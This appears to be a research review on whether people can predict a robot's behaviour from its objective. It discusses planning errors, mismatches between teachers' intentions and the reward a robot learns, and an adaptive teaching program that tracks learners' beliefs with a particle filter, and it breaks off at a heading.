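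People seem to value methods that work beyond the case in front of them. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught online participants a simple programming language and had them compare pairs of programs that steered an agent through a maze. Even when both programs made exactly the same moves in the maze shown and failed to reach the goal, participants tended to prefer the program that would solve more of the other possible mazes. The study, which had 598 participants across three tasks, measured what people think makes a program better, so it is not evidence about how they predict robots.

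How much accuracy matters also depends on which predictions are wrong. Someone who predicts from resemblance to past behavior may be right 95% of the time but wrong when a small change in the surroundings reverses the robot's choice. For example, if a blocked aisle sends a warehouse robot through a walkway it normally avoids, a worker who has learned its usual rounds will expect the walkway to be clear.

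## Why might someone who knows the objective predict wrongly?

To predict a robot's route from its objective, a person has to know roughly what weights the objective uses, notice everything on the map that it counts, and find the best route. The prediction will still be wrong if the robot doesn't take that route. Most scoring schemes treat a failure at any of these steps as a misunderstanding of the objective.

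Suppose participants predict the delivery robot's route on a new map with a two-step detour around one mud tile. The robot should go around.

| Step | What goes wrong | Participant predicts | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the right weights | The participant thinks the mud penalty is 1 | Through | Around |
| Noticing the relevant features | The participant overlooks the mud tile | Through | Around |
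| Planning the best behavior | The participant counts the detour as four extra steps | Through | Around |
| The robot acting optimally | The robot makes a planning mistake | Around | Through |

Only the first participant is wrong about the objective, but all four get the same mark. The first three give the same answer, so a researcher can't tell them apart from this question alone. Mistakes can also cancel out. Someone who thinks the mud penalty is 5 and counts a four-step detour as six steps will correctly predict that the robot goes through the mud.

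A person can also fail at the second step by not realizing that a feature matters, which is a real gap in their knowledge of the objective. Watching the robot doesn't always fix this. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people who watched a robot arm act on its learned reward often misidentified the feature that the reward left underspecified. People can also think an irrelevant feature matters, like the participants in the study by Lage and colleagues who thought an agent was heading for the center of the screen.

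### Close calls

A simple model of a noisy planner, who slips more often when two routes are almost equally good, is

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the difference in reward between the two routes, according to what the participant believes. With a gap of 0 the participant tosses a coin, and with a gap of 5 they choose the better route more than 99% of the time.

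Someone who knows that the mud penalty is 3 faces a gap of 1 both on the map with a two-step detour (3 against 2) and on the map with a four-step detour (3 against 4). They are right 73% of the time on each map. The table compares them with people who plan equally well but assume the wrong penalty.

| Believed mud penalty | Right when d = 2 | Right when d = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 98% | 55% |
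| 1.5 | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| 3 (correct) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Under 1% | 50% |

The person who knows the objective predicts best on average, but on each map someone with a wrong belief does better. Someone who exaggerates the mud penalty finds the choice easy on the map with the two-step detour, and someone who ignores mud finds it easy on the map with the four-step detour.

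The percentages depend on how careful people are. If the gap mattered three times as much to them, the person who knows the objective would be right 95% of the time. But greater care doesn't remove the problem. A detour can separate a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 5 only if it is longer than three steps and shorter than five, so the gap is always smaller than 2 for the person who knows the objective. That person is therefore most likely to predict wrongly in the situations that distinguish between similar objectives.

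When the rival beliefs are further apart, the researcher has some choice of maps. If participants believe the penalty is either 3 or 10, perfect planners would reveal their belief on any map with a detour of four, six or eight steps. For noisy planners, the expected information is 0.52 bits at four steps, 0.80 at six and 0.70 at eight. The six-step map works best because six is near the midpoint between the two penalties, so the decision isn't close under either belief.

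Researchers can also widen the gaps by using more mud. With three mud tiles in a row and a 12-step detour, a penalty of 3 per tile makes going through better by 3, and a penalty of 5 makes going around better by 3. The noisy planner would then follow their belief 95% of the time. This works only if people respond to the absolute difference. If they judge routes by proportion, comparing 9 with 12 is no easier than comparing 3 with 4, and a bigger map gives them more chances to miscount tiles.

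### People who knew the weights and missed the better route

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) gave participants the weights for a robot's competing goals, so nobody had to infer them. The robot had to deliver a package in a building while limiting travel time, expected collisions and intrusion on people in private areas. Each participant received the weights as a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. The route was the best on about half of the maps, and on the others the robot had planned with different weights.

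All participants saw the proposed route on a map, along with its time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternative routes and read what each would gain and lose. The researchers checked that participants could work out a route's total cost, with an optional calculator, and included one easy problem. They excluded seven people who gave invalid answers, leaving 99 people and 297 judgments.

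Seeing the alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The study's regression coefficients imply the following accuracies for a typical participant on a typical map.

| What participants saw | Proposed route was the best | A better route existed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed route only | 68% | 44% |
| Proposed route and alternatives | 89% | 75% |

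When they weren't given alternative routes, people who knew every weight and could apply them still failed to spot a bad route more than half the time. They could score the route they were given, but to reject it they had to find a better one themselves. Participants were about as confident on these maps as on the others (p = 0.89), so they didn't seem to notice when they had missed something.

This is strong evidence that people can know an objective and fail at planning. But participants judged a proposed route rather than predicting one, and a proposal may discourage people from looking for other routes. Lee and colleagues cite the study as suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function. However, both groups saw the robot's route, and the improvement came from seeing the routes it had rejected.

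### Better descriptions without better forecasts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations helped people describe an agent and predict its actions. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four quadrants at each decision. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, were in four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most influenced the agent. A third saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each attack, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

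Participants predicted 14 attacks. After each prediction, they saw the agent's action and their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score.

The group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none (p = 0.005), but showed no such benefit in predicting its actions. No group's predictions improved with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. On one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations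 also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), concludes that the combination placed a disproportionate mental load on participants.

Some decisions were hard for everyone. On two of them, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On another, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or threatened an ally.

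The agent's mistakes may have added to the difficulty. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random, so it learned to expect large penalties for it, even though it no longer attacked them when it had another choice. Someone who knew only the game's scoring rules would not have predicted this. Only eight participants mentioned it, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

Anderson and colleagues' results show that an explanation can improve descriptions without improving forecasts. They don't show that people who knew the agent's weights predicted badly, because someone can know that an agent maximizes its score without knowing how it weighs a fort against a tank. Participants also made their first prediction before seeing any explanation, but wrote their descriptions after seeing all the explanations.

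Scoring predictions only as right or wrong doesn't seem to explain the lack of a benefit. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) rescored the same predictions using the agent's estimate of how much value each wrong choice would lose. On the first decision, for example, the agent valued its four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313, so a wrong answer lost between 59 and 344 points. The groups still did not differ significantly (p = 0.87).

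### Testing knowledge and planning separately

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 51 and 47 participants, that tested each participant on both an objective and the behavior it leads to. Participants saw color-coded maps that summarized a reward function by grouping things with similar rewards. Some summaries were accurate, and others were coarse or grouped things in ways that had little to do with the reward.

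Participants then ranked features by importance. The researchers listed every pairwise comparison in this ranking and in the true one, and computed a score by dividing the number of comparisons that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. For example, if the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, for a score of 0.5.

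Participants also drew the best path they could, which the researchers scored with a form of regret:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ) is the participant's regret, and ξ⁻ is the worst possible path. Dividing the regret by the difference in reward between the best and worst paths keeps the score between 0 and 1 even when all rewards are negative, unlike the optimality ratio. The task needs a time limit because there is no worst path if the robot can wander forever.

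The table shows how strongly each score fell as the summaries became less accurate.

| Task | Correlation with ranking score | Correlation with path score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid with rewards that fall with distance from one tile | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colored samples, smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant |
| Colored samples, rewards that jump | −0.40 | Weak, not significant |

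The grids showed participants the summary on the same layout they had to cross. With the colored samples, participants had to look up each color's value on a separate chart and then plan a path on another grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step may have weakened the link between the summary and the path. They also note that some people with useless summaries found the best path by guessing.

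The ranking may have tracked the summaries more closely partly because it was closer to what the summaries showed. People can also rank perfectly without knowing the precise weights. Someone who thinks the delivery robot's mud penalty is 10 will correctly rank mud above steps but wrongly predict that the robot takes a four-step detour. To find out whether wrong predictions come from errors in planning, researchers also need to ask people about the trade-off.

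Objectives with more features are harder both to learn and to plan with. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function and found that people understood the reward less well and had a higher workload when it had more features. Giving people the reward information directly worked well however many features there were, but giving them all or nearly all of it was associated with more mental work. Grouping the features into broader concepts was the next most effective approach and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

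Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, check a reward function by comparing a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking the function implies. Participants in a prediction test could likewise rank several routes as the robot would. Someone who swapped two nearly equal routes but put an aimless walk last would get most of the credit. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports that explanations raised 12 people's ratings of their own understanding (p = 0.026) and lowered their workload, but such ratings can't show which step of a prediction improved. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have the same people state a robot's weights, plan with weights they are given, and predict the robot's behavior.

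### Making slips matter less

With more questions, random slips are less likely to produce a very low score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of maps with two-step and four-step detours. The noisy planner who knows the mud penalty has a 20% chance of getting no more than half the answers right on six questions, but only a 2% chance on 20. Their expected score is 73% on both tests, so most people like them would still fail if the passing mark were 90%.

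The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the total. Someone who knows the objective but sometimes slips will miss some maps of each kind, while someone who thinks the penalty is 10 will miss almost only the four-step maps. Researchers can also repeat a map in mirror image. A person who slipped may answer differently the second time, but someone with a wrong belief will usually repeat the mistake. So will someone with a bad planning habit, such as forgetting to count the steps back from a detour.

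Regret scoring helps only if the test includes some decisions that are not close. On the maps with two-step and four-step detours, every wrong answer loses exactly 1, so regret adds nothing to counting errors. Adding a map with an eight-step detour, where a wrong answer loses 5, changes this:

| Believed mud penalty | Expected accuracy on the three maps | Expected total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 82% | 0.6 |
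| 10 | 37% | 5.4 |

The person who knows the objective almost never makes the costly mistake, while the other makes it 88% of the time.

Koujalgi and colleagues also tried partial credit in a new experiment. They had 86 people predict four moves by an AI in a game like tic-tac-toe, played on a board with 36 squares. On the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people chose exactly the right square. On the second move, 62% chose the same wrong square, which was one of the AI's top four choices. Exact-match scoring gives them no credit. But with partial credit, the researchers found only one significant difference between groups who saw different explanations, on the first move (p = 0.04), partly because floor and ceiling effects remained.

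Another remedy is to show participants the candidate routes with their step and mud counts, such as "four steps, one mud tile" and "eight steps, no mud", so that they only have to weigh the routes, not find or measure them. Sukkerd and colleagues' results suggest that this could help a lot, and their method for choosing alternatives would suit a prediction test. For each feature in the robot's objective, the method looks for a route that does better on that feature while giving up as little as possible on the others. However, the counts also reveal which features matter, and a pedestrian watching a real robot won't have them. Researchers could show counts on half of the questions and use the difference in accuracy to estimate how much accuracy people lose through planning errors.

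Finally, researchers can add a group that knows the weights. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes teaching participants the reward values of a delivery grid by having them control the agent on maps that each introduced one or two ideas, and later testing their comprehension. In a prediction test, this group's score would show how well people can do when their only difficulty is planning. Suppose it scores 73%, a group that saw no demonstrations scores 50%, and a group that saw them scores 65%. The demonstrations have then provided about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing the weights, although 65% looks mediocre on its own. If the group that knows the weights does no better than the group that saw no demonstrations, the test is too hard to show whether anyone understands the objective.

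## What changes when the person tested has taught the robot?

When researchers ask someone who has taught a robot to predict its behavior, the teacher may base the prediction on what they meant the robot to learn instead of what it did learn. Where both objectives lead to the same behavior, a correct prediction doesn't show whether the teacher knows the learned objective.

Suppose a teacher steers the delivery robot across several practice maps to teach it to avoid mud. On every map the mud is in the middle and the left edge is dry, so the teacher always takes the left edge. These demonstrations fit an objective that penalizes mud and one that penalizes distance from the left edge equally well, and the robot learns the second. The table shows how well a teacher who thinks the robot avoids mud would predict its behavior on four test maps.

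| Test map | Route the teacher intended | Route the robot takes | Teacher's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud in the middle, as in the demonstrations | Left edge | Left edge | Right |
| Mud in the middle, shorter dry route on the right | Right-hand route | Left edge | Wrong |
| Mud on the left edge, dry middle | Middle | Left edge, through the mud | Wrong |
| No mud | Middle | Left edge | Wrong |

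A researcher who tests only on maps like those in the demonstrations will give this teacher full marks. When the person tested is the teacher, the intended objective should therefore come first on the list of rival objectives.

The better a robot learns what its teacher intended, the less you can tell from the teacher's total score whether they understand its learned objective. Suppose a teacher always predicts that the robot will do what they intended. If it does so on four of ten test maps, the teacher scores 40%. If more teaching raises that to nine, the teacher scores 90% without having changed their mind. A teacher who knows the learned objective and plans well scores 100% both times, so the gap between the two teachers shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10.

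Researchers can address this by scoring each forecast twice, against the robot's behavior and against the teacher's intention, and by separately reporting results for maps where the behavior and intention differ. It also helps to offer at least three routes. If there are only two, every wrong answer on such a map matches the intention, even if the teacher was guessing. A guesser choosing among three routes picks the intended one only a third of the time, while a teacher who forecasts the intention picks it almost every time.

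### Teaching a robot, then predicting it

Scoring against the teacher's intention requires knowing it, and the simplest way to know it is to assign it. In their 2024 study, Gu and colleagues told 26 university staff and students to steer a simulated robot to a preferred goal if the robot could reach it within a limited number of moves, and otherwise to a second goal. Participants gave five demonstrations at a time, from starting positions they chose. The robot slipped sideways on a fifth of their moves, which made the demonstrations noisy.

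After each set of five, the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward function with a separate weight for each position on the grid, then computed a policy from it. The weights could make one goal more attractive than the other, but the reward function had no feature for the number of moves left, so the robot could not learn the rule exactly as its teachers understood it. The weights also would not apply to a different grid. Predicting this robot meant knowing where it would go on one familiar map, which takes much less generalization than predicting the delivery robot on a new map.

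Half of the participants watched five simulated runs of the learned policy after each set. A program ran the policy from positions across the grid and counted a run as a success if it ended at a goal the teacher had demonstrated. It then picked five runs with roughly the same mix of successes and failures as all the runs. It rounded the number of failures up, so if the robot succeeded from 70% of positions, the teacher would see three successes and two failures. All participants could see the percentage of positions from which the robot succeeded. Teaching ended when this passed 95% or after ten sets, unless the participant wanted to continue.

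After the first set of demonstrations and again after the last, participants predicted five actions and five destinations (the preferred goal, the other goal or neither) and rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 7.

The group that watched runs was significantly more accurate on all four measures (actions and destinations, early and late). Both groups also improved significantly between the two tests, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.008. Because of a data-processing error, the researchers left out six participants' destination forecasts. The averages are consistent with ten people remaining in each group, so one person could change a group's average destination score by up to half an answer.

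### Did the teachers improve, or did the robot?

The group that saw no runs improved from 1.90 correct destinations out of five to 3.90. These teachers may have worked out more about how the robot learned, and one credited remembering how they had trained it. But teachers who predicted both times that the robot would do what they intended would show the same gain if it did so from 38% of the tested positions at first and 78% at the end. Gu and colleagues did not compare the predictions with the intention, so their results can't separate these explanations. They could find out by rescoring the same answers against the intention, which they had assigned.

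A reliable robot also makes guessing easier. Once it reaches a goal from every position, "neither" is never the right answer, and participants can see this from the percentage on the screen. Someone who guesses between the two goals will average 2.5 out of five, compared with 1.67 for someone who guesses among all three answers.

By the end, every robot in the group that watched runs succeeded from 100% of positions. That group's final average was 4.80 out of five, so its members must have known which goal the robot would reach, not just that it would reach one. But they already knew which goal they had wanted from each part of the grid, and if the robot had mostly learned this, they could also have scored close to five by predicting what they had intended. The average and spread imply that eight of the ten people got all five destinations right and the other two got four, so the test was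 too easy to show much about who knew the robot best.

The robots' reliability probably explains less of the final difference between the groups. Four of the participants who saw no runs used all ten sets and still had robots that failed from some positions. But all but one participant across both groups eventually had a robot that succeeded from more than 80% of positions, while the group without runs mispredicted 22% of final destinations. Failures are unlikely to account for all of those errors. Some of the robots probably went to a goal their teachers did not expect, which still counted as a success because either goal was acceptable.

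The early test is the fairest comparison because both groups had given five demonstrations without feedback, so their robots should have been about equally good. The group that then watched five runs averaged 1.4 more correct destinations and about 0.8 more correct actions than the other group. Watching seems to have corrected some of the teachers' assumptions. One participant said the first runs "kind of caught me off guard", and another concluded that the learning process had "only captured what I've shown".

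Even so, this is limited evidence that they understood the learned objective. The test positions were on the same grid as the runs, so some may have been on a path the participant had just watched. The mix of successes and failures also gave people an idea of how often to answer "neither".

Teachers who saw no runs were less accurate, but they were significantly less certain on only one of the four measures, the final destinations. The groups' ratings of how well they understood what the robot had learned also did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, these results are what one would expect if teachers were predicting what they had meant to teach, which is just as clear to them whether or not the robot has learned it.

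Forecasts of single actions had a different problem. The group that watched runs had a final average of 4.00 out of five, and the spread implies that 11 of the 13 people got exactly four right. Gu and colleagues suggest that several actions may have been about equally good from some positions. If so, even someone who knew the robot's objective perfectly would have had to guess.

### Finding the flaw by watching

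Noticing that a robot does not behave as intended is easier than working out which part of its objective is wrong. The May 2026 study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests that seeing the robot's behavior once is often not enough to identify the faulty part.

Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The researchers told them all the goals of the task: keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The arm's learned reward left one goal underspecified, either distance from a laptop or distance from a person. Before giving corrective demonstrations, participants either got no information, watched the arm carry out one trajectory, or heard which goal was underspecified. Each person went through all three conditions.

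When the arm named the consideration, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it in their demonstrations. When they only watched the arm move, they often emphasized the wrong one, even though there were only four options. Demonstrations given after watching also improved the learned reward no more than demonstrations given with no information (p = 0.97). This is less direct evidence of what people understood, because the learned reward also depends on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations.

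A single trajectory is hard to diagnose because several flaws can produce it. An arm that passes close to a laptop may have too small a penalty for being near electronics, or too large a penalty for being near the person on the other side. A teacher who sees the delivery robot walk through mud along the left edge can tell that something went wrong, but not whether the robot has no penalty for mud or one that is smaller than its penalty for leaving the edge. To find out, the teacher would need to see the robot choose between a muddy route and a dry one equally far from the edge.

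The study therefore shows the limits of watching one run, and the researchers did not choose that run to help people tell the possible flaws apart. A few well-chosen runs might have taught people much more. The participants also had not given the original demonstrations, so memories of teaching the arm could not have misled them. Five of the 12 preferred watching the arm to the other two conditions, and one of them said that seeing its path made flaws easier to identify. Watching can evidently feel informative even when people often draw the wrong conclusion from it.

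### Robots that cannot learn what they are taught

Researchers can guarantee a gap between the intended and learned objectives by preventing the robot from learning part of what a person teaches it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes an experiment in which a robot arm had to learn three of a person's preferences: which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The arm asked 12 questions, each time showing two movements for the person to choose between. Whatever people answered, it never learned which cup they wanted. The ten participants rated from 1 to 7 how well it had learned each preference.

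When the arm chose its questions only to gather information, participants gave middling ratings to all three preferences, including the two it had learned. When it chose questions that also reflected what it had learned so far, participants recognized that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The difference between the two versions was significant for all three preferences (p < 0.001).

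Teachers don't always assume that their lessons worked. In a second task, the same people could stop teaching once they thought the arm was ready to work alone. It was typically ready after two to four questions. With the information-gathering questions, participants answered all 12 without declaring it ready, whereas with the more revealing questions they stopped after about six. In a prediction test, teachers who underestimate a robot like this might forecast mistakes that it no longer makes, when they would have done better to predict the behavior they intended to teach.

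Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, put a number on errors in both directions. They had 87 people online teach a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. One version of the learner had no feature for shape, so it could not learn the outer-ring rule. The researchers calculated

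discrepancy = teacher's rating of the learner's understanding − learner's actual performance

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive result means that the teacher overestimates the learner.

Each person taught once without feedback and then once with it. In the feedback round, before the teacher's choice appeared, the learner moved toward the bin where it expected the object to go. This reverses the prediction test, because the robot predicts the teacher's choice. Each wrong guess shows the teacher a case where the learned and intended objectives differ. For the learner that could not represent shape, feedback greatly reduced the discrepancy on the outer-ring rule (p < 0.0001). Teachers also gave this learner more examples than they had without feedback, and continued until they realized it could not learn the rule. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the feedback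 round was always second.

The benefit depended on people understanding the signal. When 17 students taught a physical robot whose only signal was a look toward the bin it expected, nine realized what the look meant. Feedback reduced the discrepancy for those nine, but only on the inner-ring rule. It did not reduce the discrepancy for the other eight students.

A discrepancy near zero is also weaker evidence than a good forecast. Suppose the learner sorts half of the outer-ring objects correctly and the teacher rates its understanding at 0.5. The discrepancy is zero, even if the teacher is completely wrong about which half.

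### Asking teachers what they meant

Outside the laboratory nobody assigns the intention, so researchers have to ask for it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, did so with 150 people who taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like sudoku. In each round, the teacher showed the robot three tokens of various colors, shapes and sizes, and typed in up to ten words what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. A language model matched the typed intention to a list of concepts, and the researchers computed

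mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

A round in which the robot learned nothing counted as a complete mismatch of 1.

This formula does not count intended concepts that the robot failed to learn. In one example from Richter and colleagues, a teacher means to show "different shapes and colors", but two of the three tokens have the same shape, so the robot learns only about colors. The researchers give the mismatch as 0.5, but their formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5. A prediction test needs both versions of the formula, since a teacher may predict wrongly either because the robot missed something they meant to teach or because it picked up something they did not. The delivery robot that keeps to the left edge has done both.

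Feedback based on this mismatch helped people teach. Those who received it taught the robot an average of 10.5 of the 13 concepts, compared with 9.5 for people who heard only whether the robot had learned something and 8.9 for people who got no feedback. But they rated the correctness of their own mental model of how the robot learns at 2.06 out of 5, slightly lower than the other groups did. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict the robot's behavior, so it is unclear whether the better teachers could have predicted it better.

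Teachers can also believe a robot is learning when it is not. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robots did not learn from the teaching, but scripted behavior, eye movements and prompt responses made them appear to. Teachers adapted to these robots by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing. But *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes earlier research in which teachers seemed to judge a learning agent by comparing the policy they inferred from its behavior with the one they wanted. People who do this distinguish the two policies, so they should be able to predict the learned one if they see enough of the agent's behavior.

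No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked teachers to predict what their robot will do in situations chosen because its learned policy would act differently from what they intended. The closest is a plan in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) to have people teach a robot the rules of a card game and count how often they wrongly believe the robot has understood them.

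The delivery robot could be used for a more direct test. Researchers would give it a feature for distance from the left edge but none for mud, and ask people to teach it to avoid mud. The teachers would then watch a few runs of the learned policy and predict the robot's route on maps where that route differs from the one they intended. A comparison group would watch the same runs without having taught the robot or heard what it was supposed to learn. Like the participants in Narayan's study, they would have no intentions for the robot. If the comparison group predicts better, the teachers' intentions are probably making their predictions worse. If both groups do badly, and the teachers' wrong answers match the intended route no more often than the comparison group's do, the runs probably gave too little information for anyone to predict the route.

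## Can test answers track what a person believes during teaching?

A test at the end of a lesson can show that someone has misunderstood a robot's objective, but too late to adjust the lesson. In 2024, Lee and colleagues built a teaching program that asks people to predict the robot's behavior partway through. It uses their answers to estimate what they believe about the feature weights and to choose what to show them next. The researchers built it in response to their 2022 study, where demonstrations chosen in advance seemed to have moved too quickly past the early ideas.

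People taught this way later made less serious mistakes, but it is much less clear that this was because the program had worked out what they believed.

### A cloud of possible beliefs

The program cannot observe a person's belief, so it keeps many guesses about it, using a method called a particle filter. Each guess, or particle, is one possible set of weights, with a number for how plausible it is that the person has those weights in mind. Roboticists use the same method to track a robot's position from unreliable sensor readings.

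To update the guesses after a demonstration, the program picks 25 that are well spread out and works out the route that a person with each belief would have expected. Wherever the expected route differs from the robot's, the comparison gives a half-space inequality like those that define a behavior equivalence class:

w · (features of the robot's route − features of the expected route) ≥ 0

In their 2022 model, Lee and colleagues eliminated every set of weights that broke such an inequality. That fails when a participant gives a wrong answer about something they were supposed to have learned, because the answer and the demonstration then point in opposite directions and leave almost nothing. The 2024 program only makes the offending guesses less plausible. It multiplies each guess's plausibility by

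1 if w · d ≥ 0, and exp(κ w · d) otherwise

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here d is the difference in features from the inequality, and both w and d are scaled to length 1. The number κ sets how harsh the penalty is. Lee set it to 2 after some experimentation, so one inequality can never cut a guess's plausibility to less than about 14% of what it was, before rescaling.

When an answer conflicts with nearly all the plausible guesses, the program adds new guesses, mostly on the side of the inequality that fits the answer. Without this reset, the program would need many more answers to correct a badly mistaken estimate.

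### One wrong answer, step by step

A lesson on the delivery robot's mud penalty has two parts: the penalty is at least two steps, and it is at most four. The program first shows the robot taking a two-step detour around a mud tile, then shows it walking through the mud where the detour would take four extra steps. The program then asks a diagnostic question about a new map that also has a four-step detour, and the participant predicts that the robot will go around.

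The program compares this route with the correct one. The features of the participant's route minus those of the robot's are (8, 0) − (4, 1) = (4, −1). Anyone who thinks the participant's route is at least as good must have weights that satisfy

(−1, −m) · (4, −1) = m − 4 ≥ 0

So the program treats the answer as evidence that the participant thinks the mud penalty is at least 4, the reverse of what the second demonstration was meant to teach. The table applies the update rule to just four guesses, which start out equally plausible. (The real program tracks many more, and a third weight for recharging.)

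| Guess at the believed mud penalty | Start | After the two-step detour | After the walk through mud | After the wrong answer | After a further demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| 10 | 25% | 34% | 28% | 37% | 30% |

Under the 2022 model, the two demonstrations would have ruled out every penalty except 3, and the wrong answer would then have ruled out 3 as well. Here the wrong answer raises the plausibility of 10 from 28% to 37%. It also raises the plausibility of 3, even though 3 doesn't fit the answer, because 3 is close to the boundary at 4 and so is marked down much less than 0 and 1.5. This is reasonable because someone who thinks the penalty is 3 faces a close call on this map and could easily make a mistake. But one answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the participant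 believes 3 or 10.

The program then shows the participant's route next to the correct one, followed by another demonstration of the same trade-off (the last column of the table) and a new question. If the participant answers correctly, the lesson moves on. If not, the program stops giving demonstrations and offers only questions and corrections until the participant gets one right. Lee and colleagues based this on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn more when they spend part of their study time being tested.

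To challenge the learner, Lee and colleagues chose diagnostic questions that look as different as possible from the demonstrations and contain more clutter, such as mud tiles that don't affect the best route. If a question looked like the demonstration, a participant could answer from memory, and the program would wrongly conclude that they had understood the trade-off. The extra demonstrations after a mistake have as little clutter as possible, to draw attention to the one thing the participant got wrong.

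Clutter on a map makes people more likely to overlook a tile or miss a route, and the program counts the resulting mistake as a wrong belief about the weights. A researcher could ask the question again on an uncluttered map before concluding that the person's belief is wrong.

### What the lessons achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the program online with 206 people and analyzed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. The partial-loop group also answered diagnostic questions and saw the correct route after a mistake. The full-loop group used the whole program, which also gave further demonstrations and questions after mistakes.

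Everyone learned both the delivery task and the harder skateboard task, then predicted the robot's path on six held-out maps for each task. The researchers used their 2022 measure to choose maps at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average regret per question.

| Group | Delivery | Skateboard | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
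| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Full-loop teaching reduced regret by 43% compared with open-loop teaching (p = 0.027). Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where the difference was significant on its own (p = 0.014). Scores on the delivery task were already good with open-loop teaching. Each step in that task carries a penalty of about 0.21 when the weights are scaled to length 1, so the open-loop group lost about one step's worth of reward per question and the full-loop group lost about three-quarters of a step's worth.

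The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and questions, 11 for delivery and 22 for skateboard, so the full-loop group did not do better just because its lessons were longer. But in that group the program gave more help to people who made more mistakes, whereas everyone in the other groups got the same amount. The researchers had to run the full-loop group first to find the medians, so they cannot have assigned people to all three groups at random. They also excluded two people from the full-loop group, one who never missed a diagnostic question and one whose lessons ran unusually long. These exclusions probably had opposite effects on the group's average.

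The groups did not differ significantly in their share of exactly correct paths, so the result depends on the regret measure. They also did not differ significantly in their ratings of their attention, how usable the lessons were, how much each demonstration or question helped, or how well they understood the robot. In the skateboard task, however, the partial-loop group found the lessons significantly less usable than the open-loop group did (2.64 vs. 3.21 out of 5), and several people in the partial-loop group asked for more demonstrations.

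Questions may lower such ratings by showing people how often they are wrong. One full-loop participant wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." In pilot tests for a later study, Narayan noticed that people often rated a question as more informative when it confirmed what they already thought. If that is typical, people could learn a lot from a correction that changes their mind and still rate it poorly.

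### Did tracking beliefs help, or did the questions?

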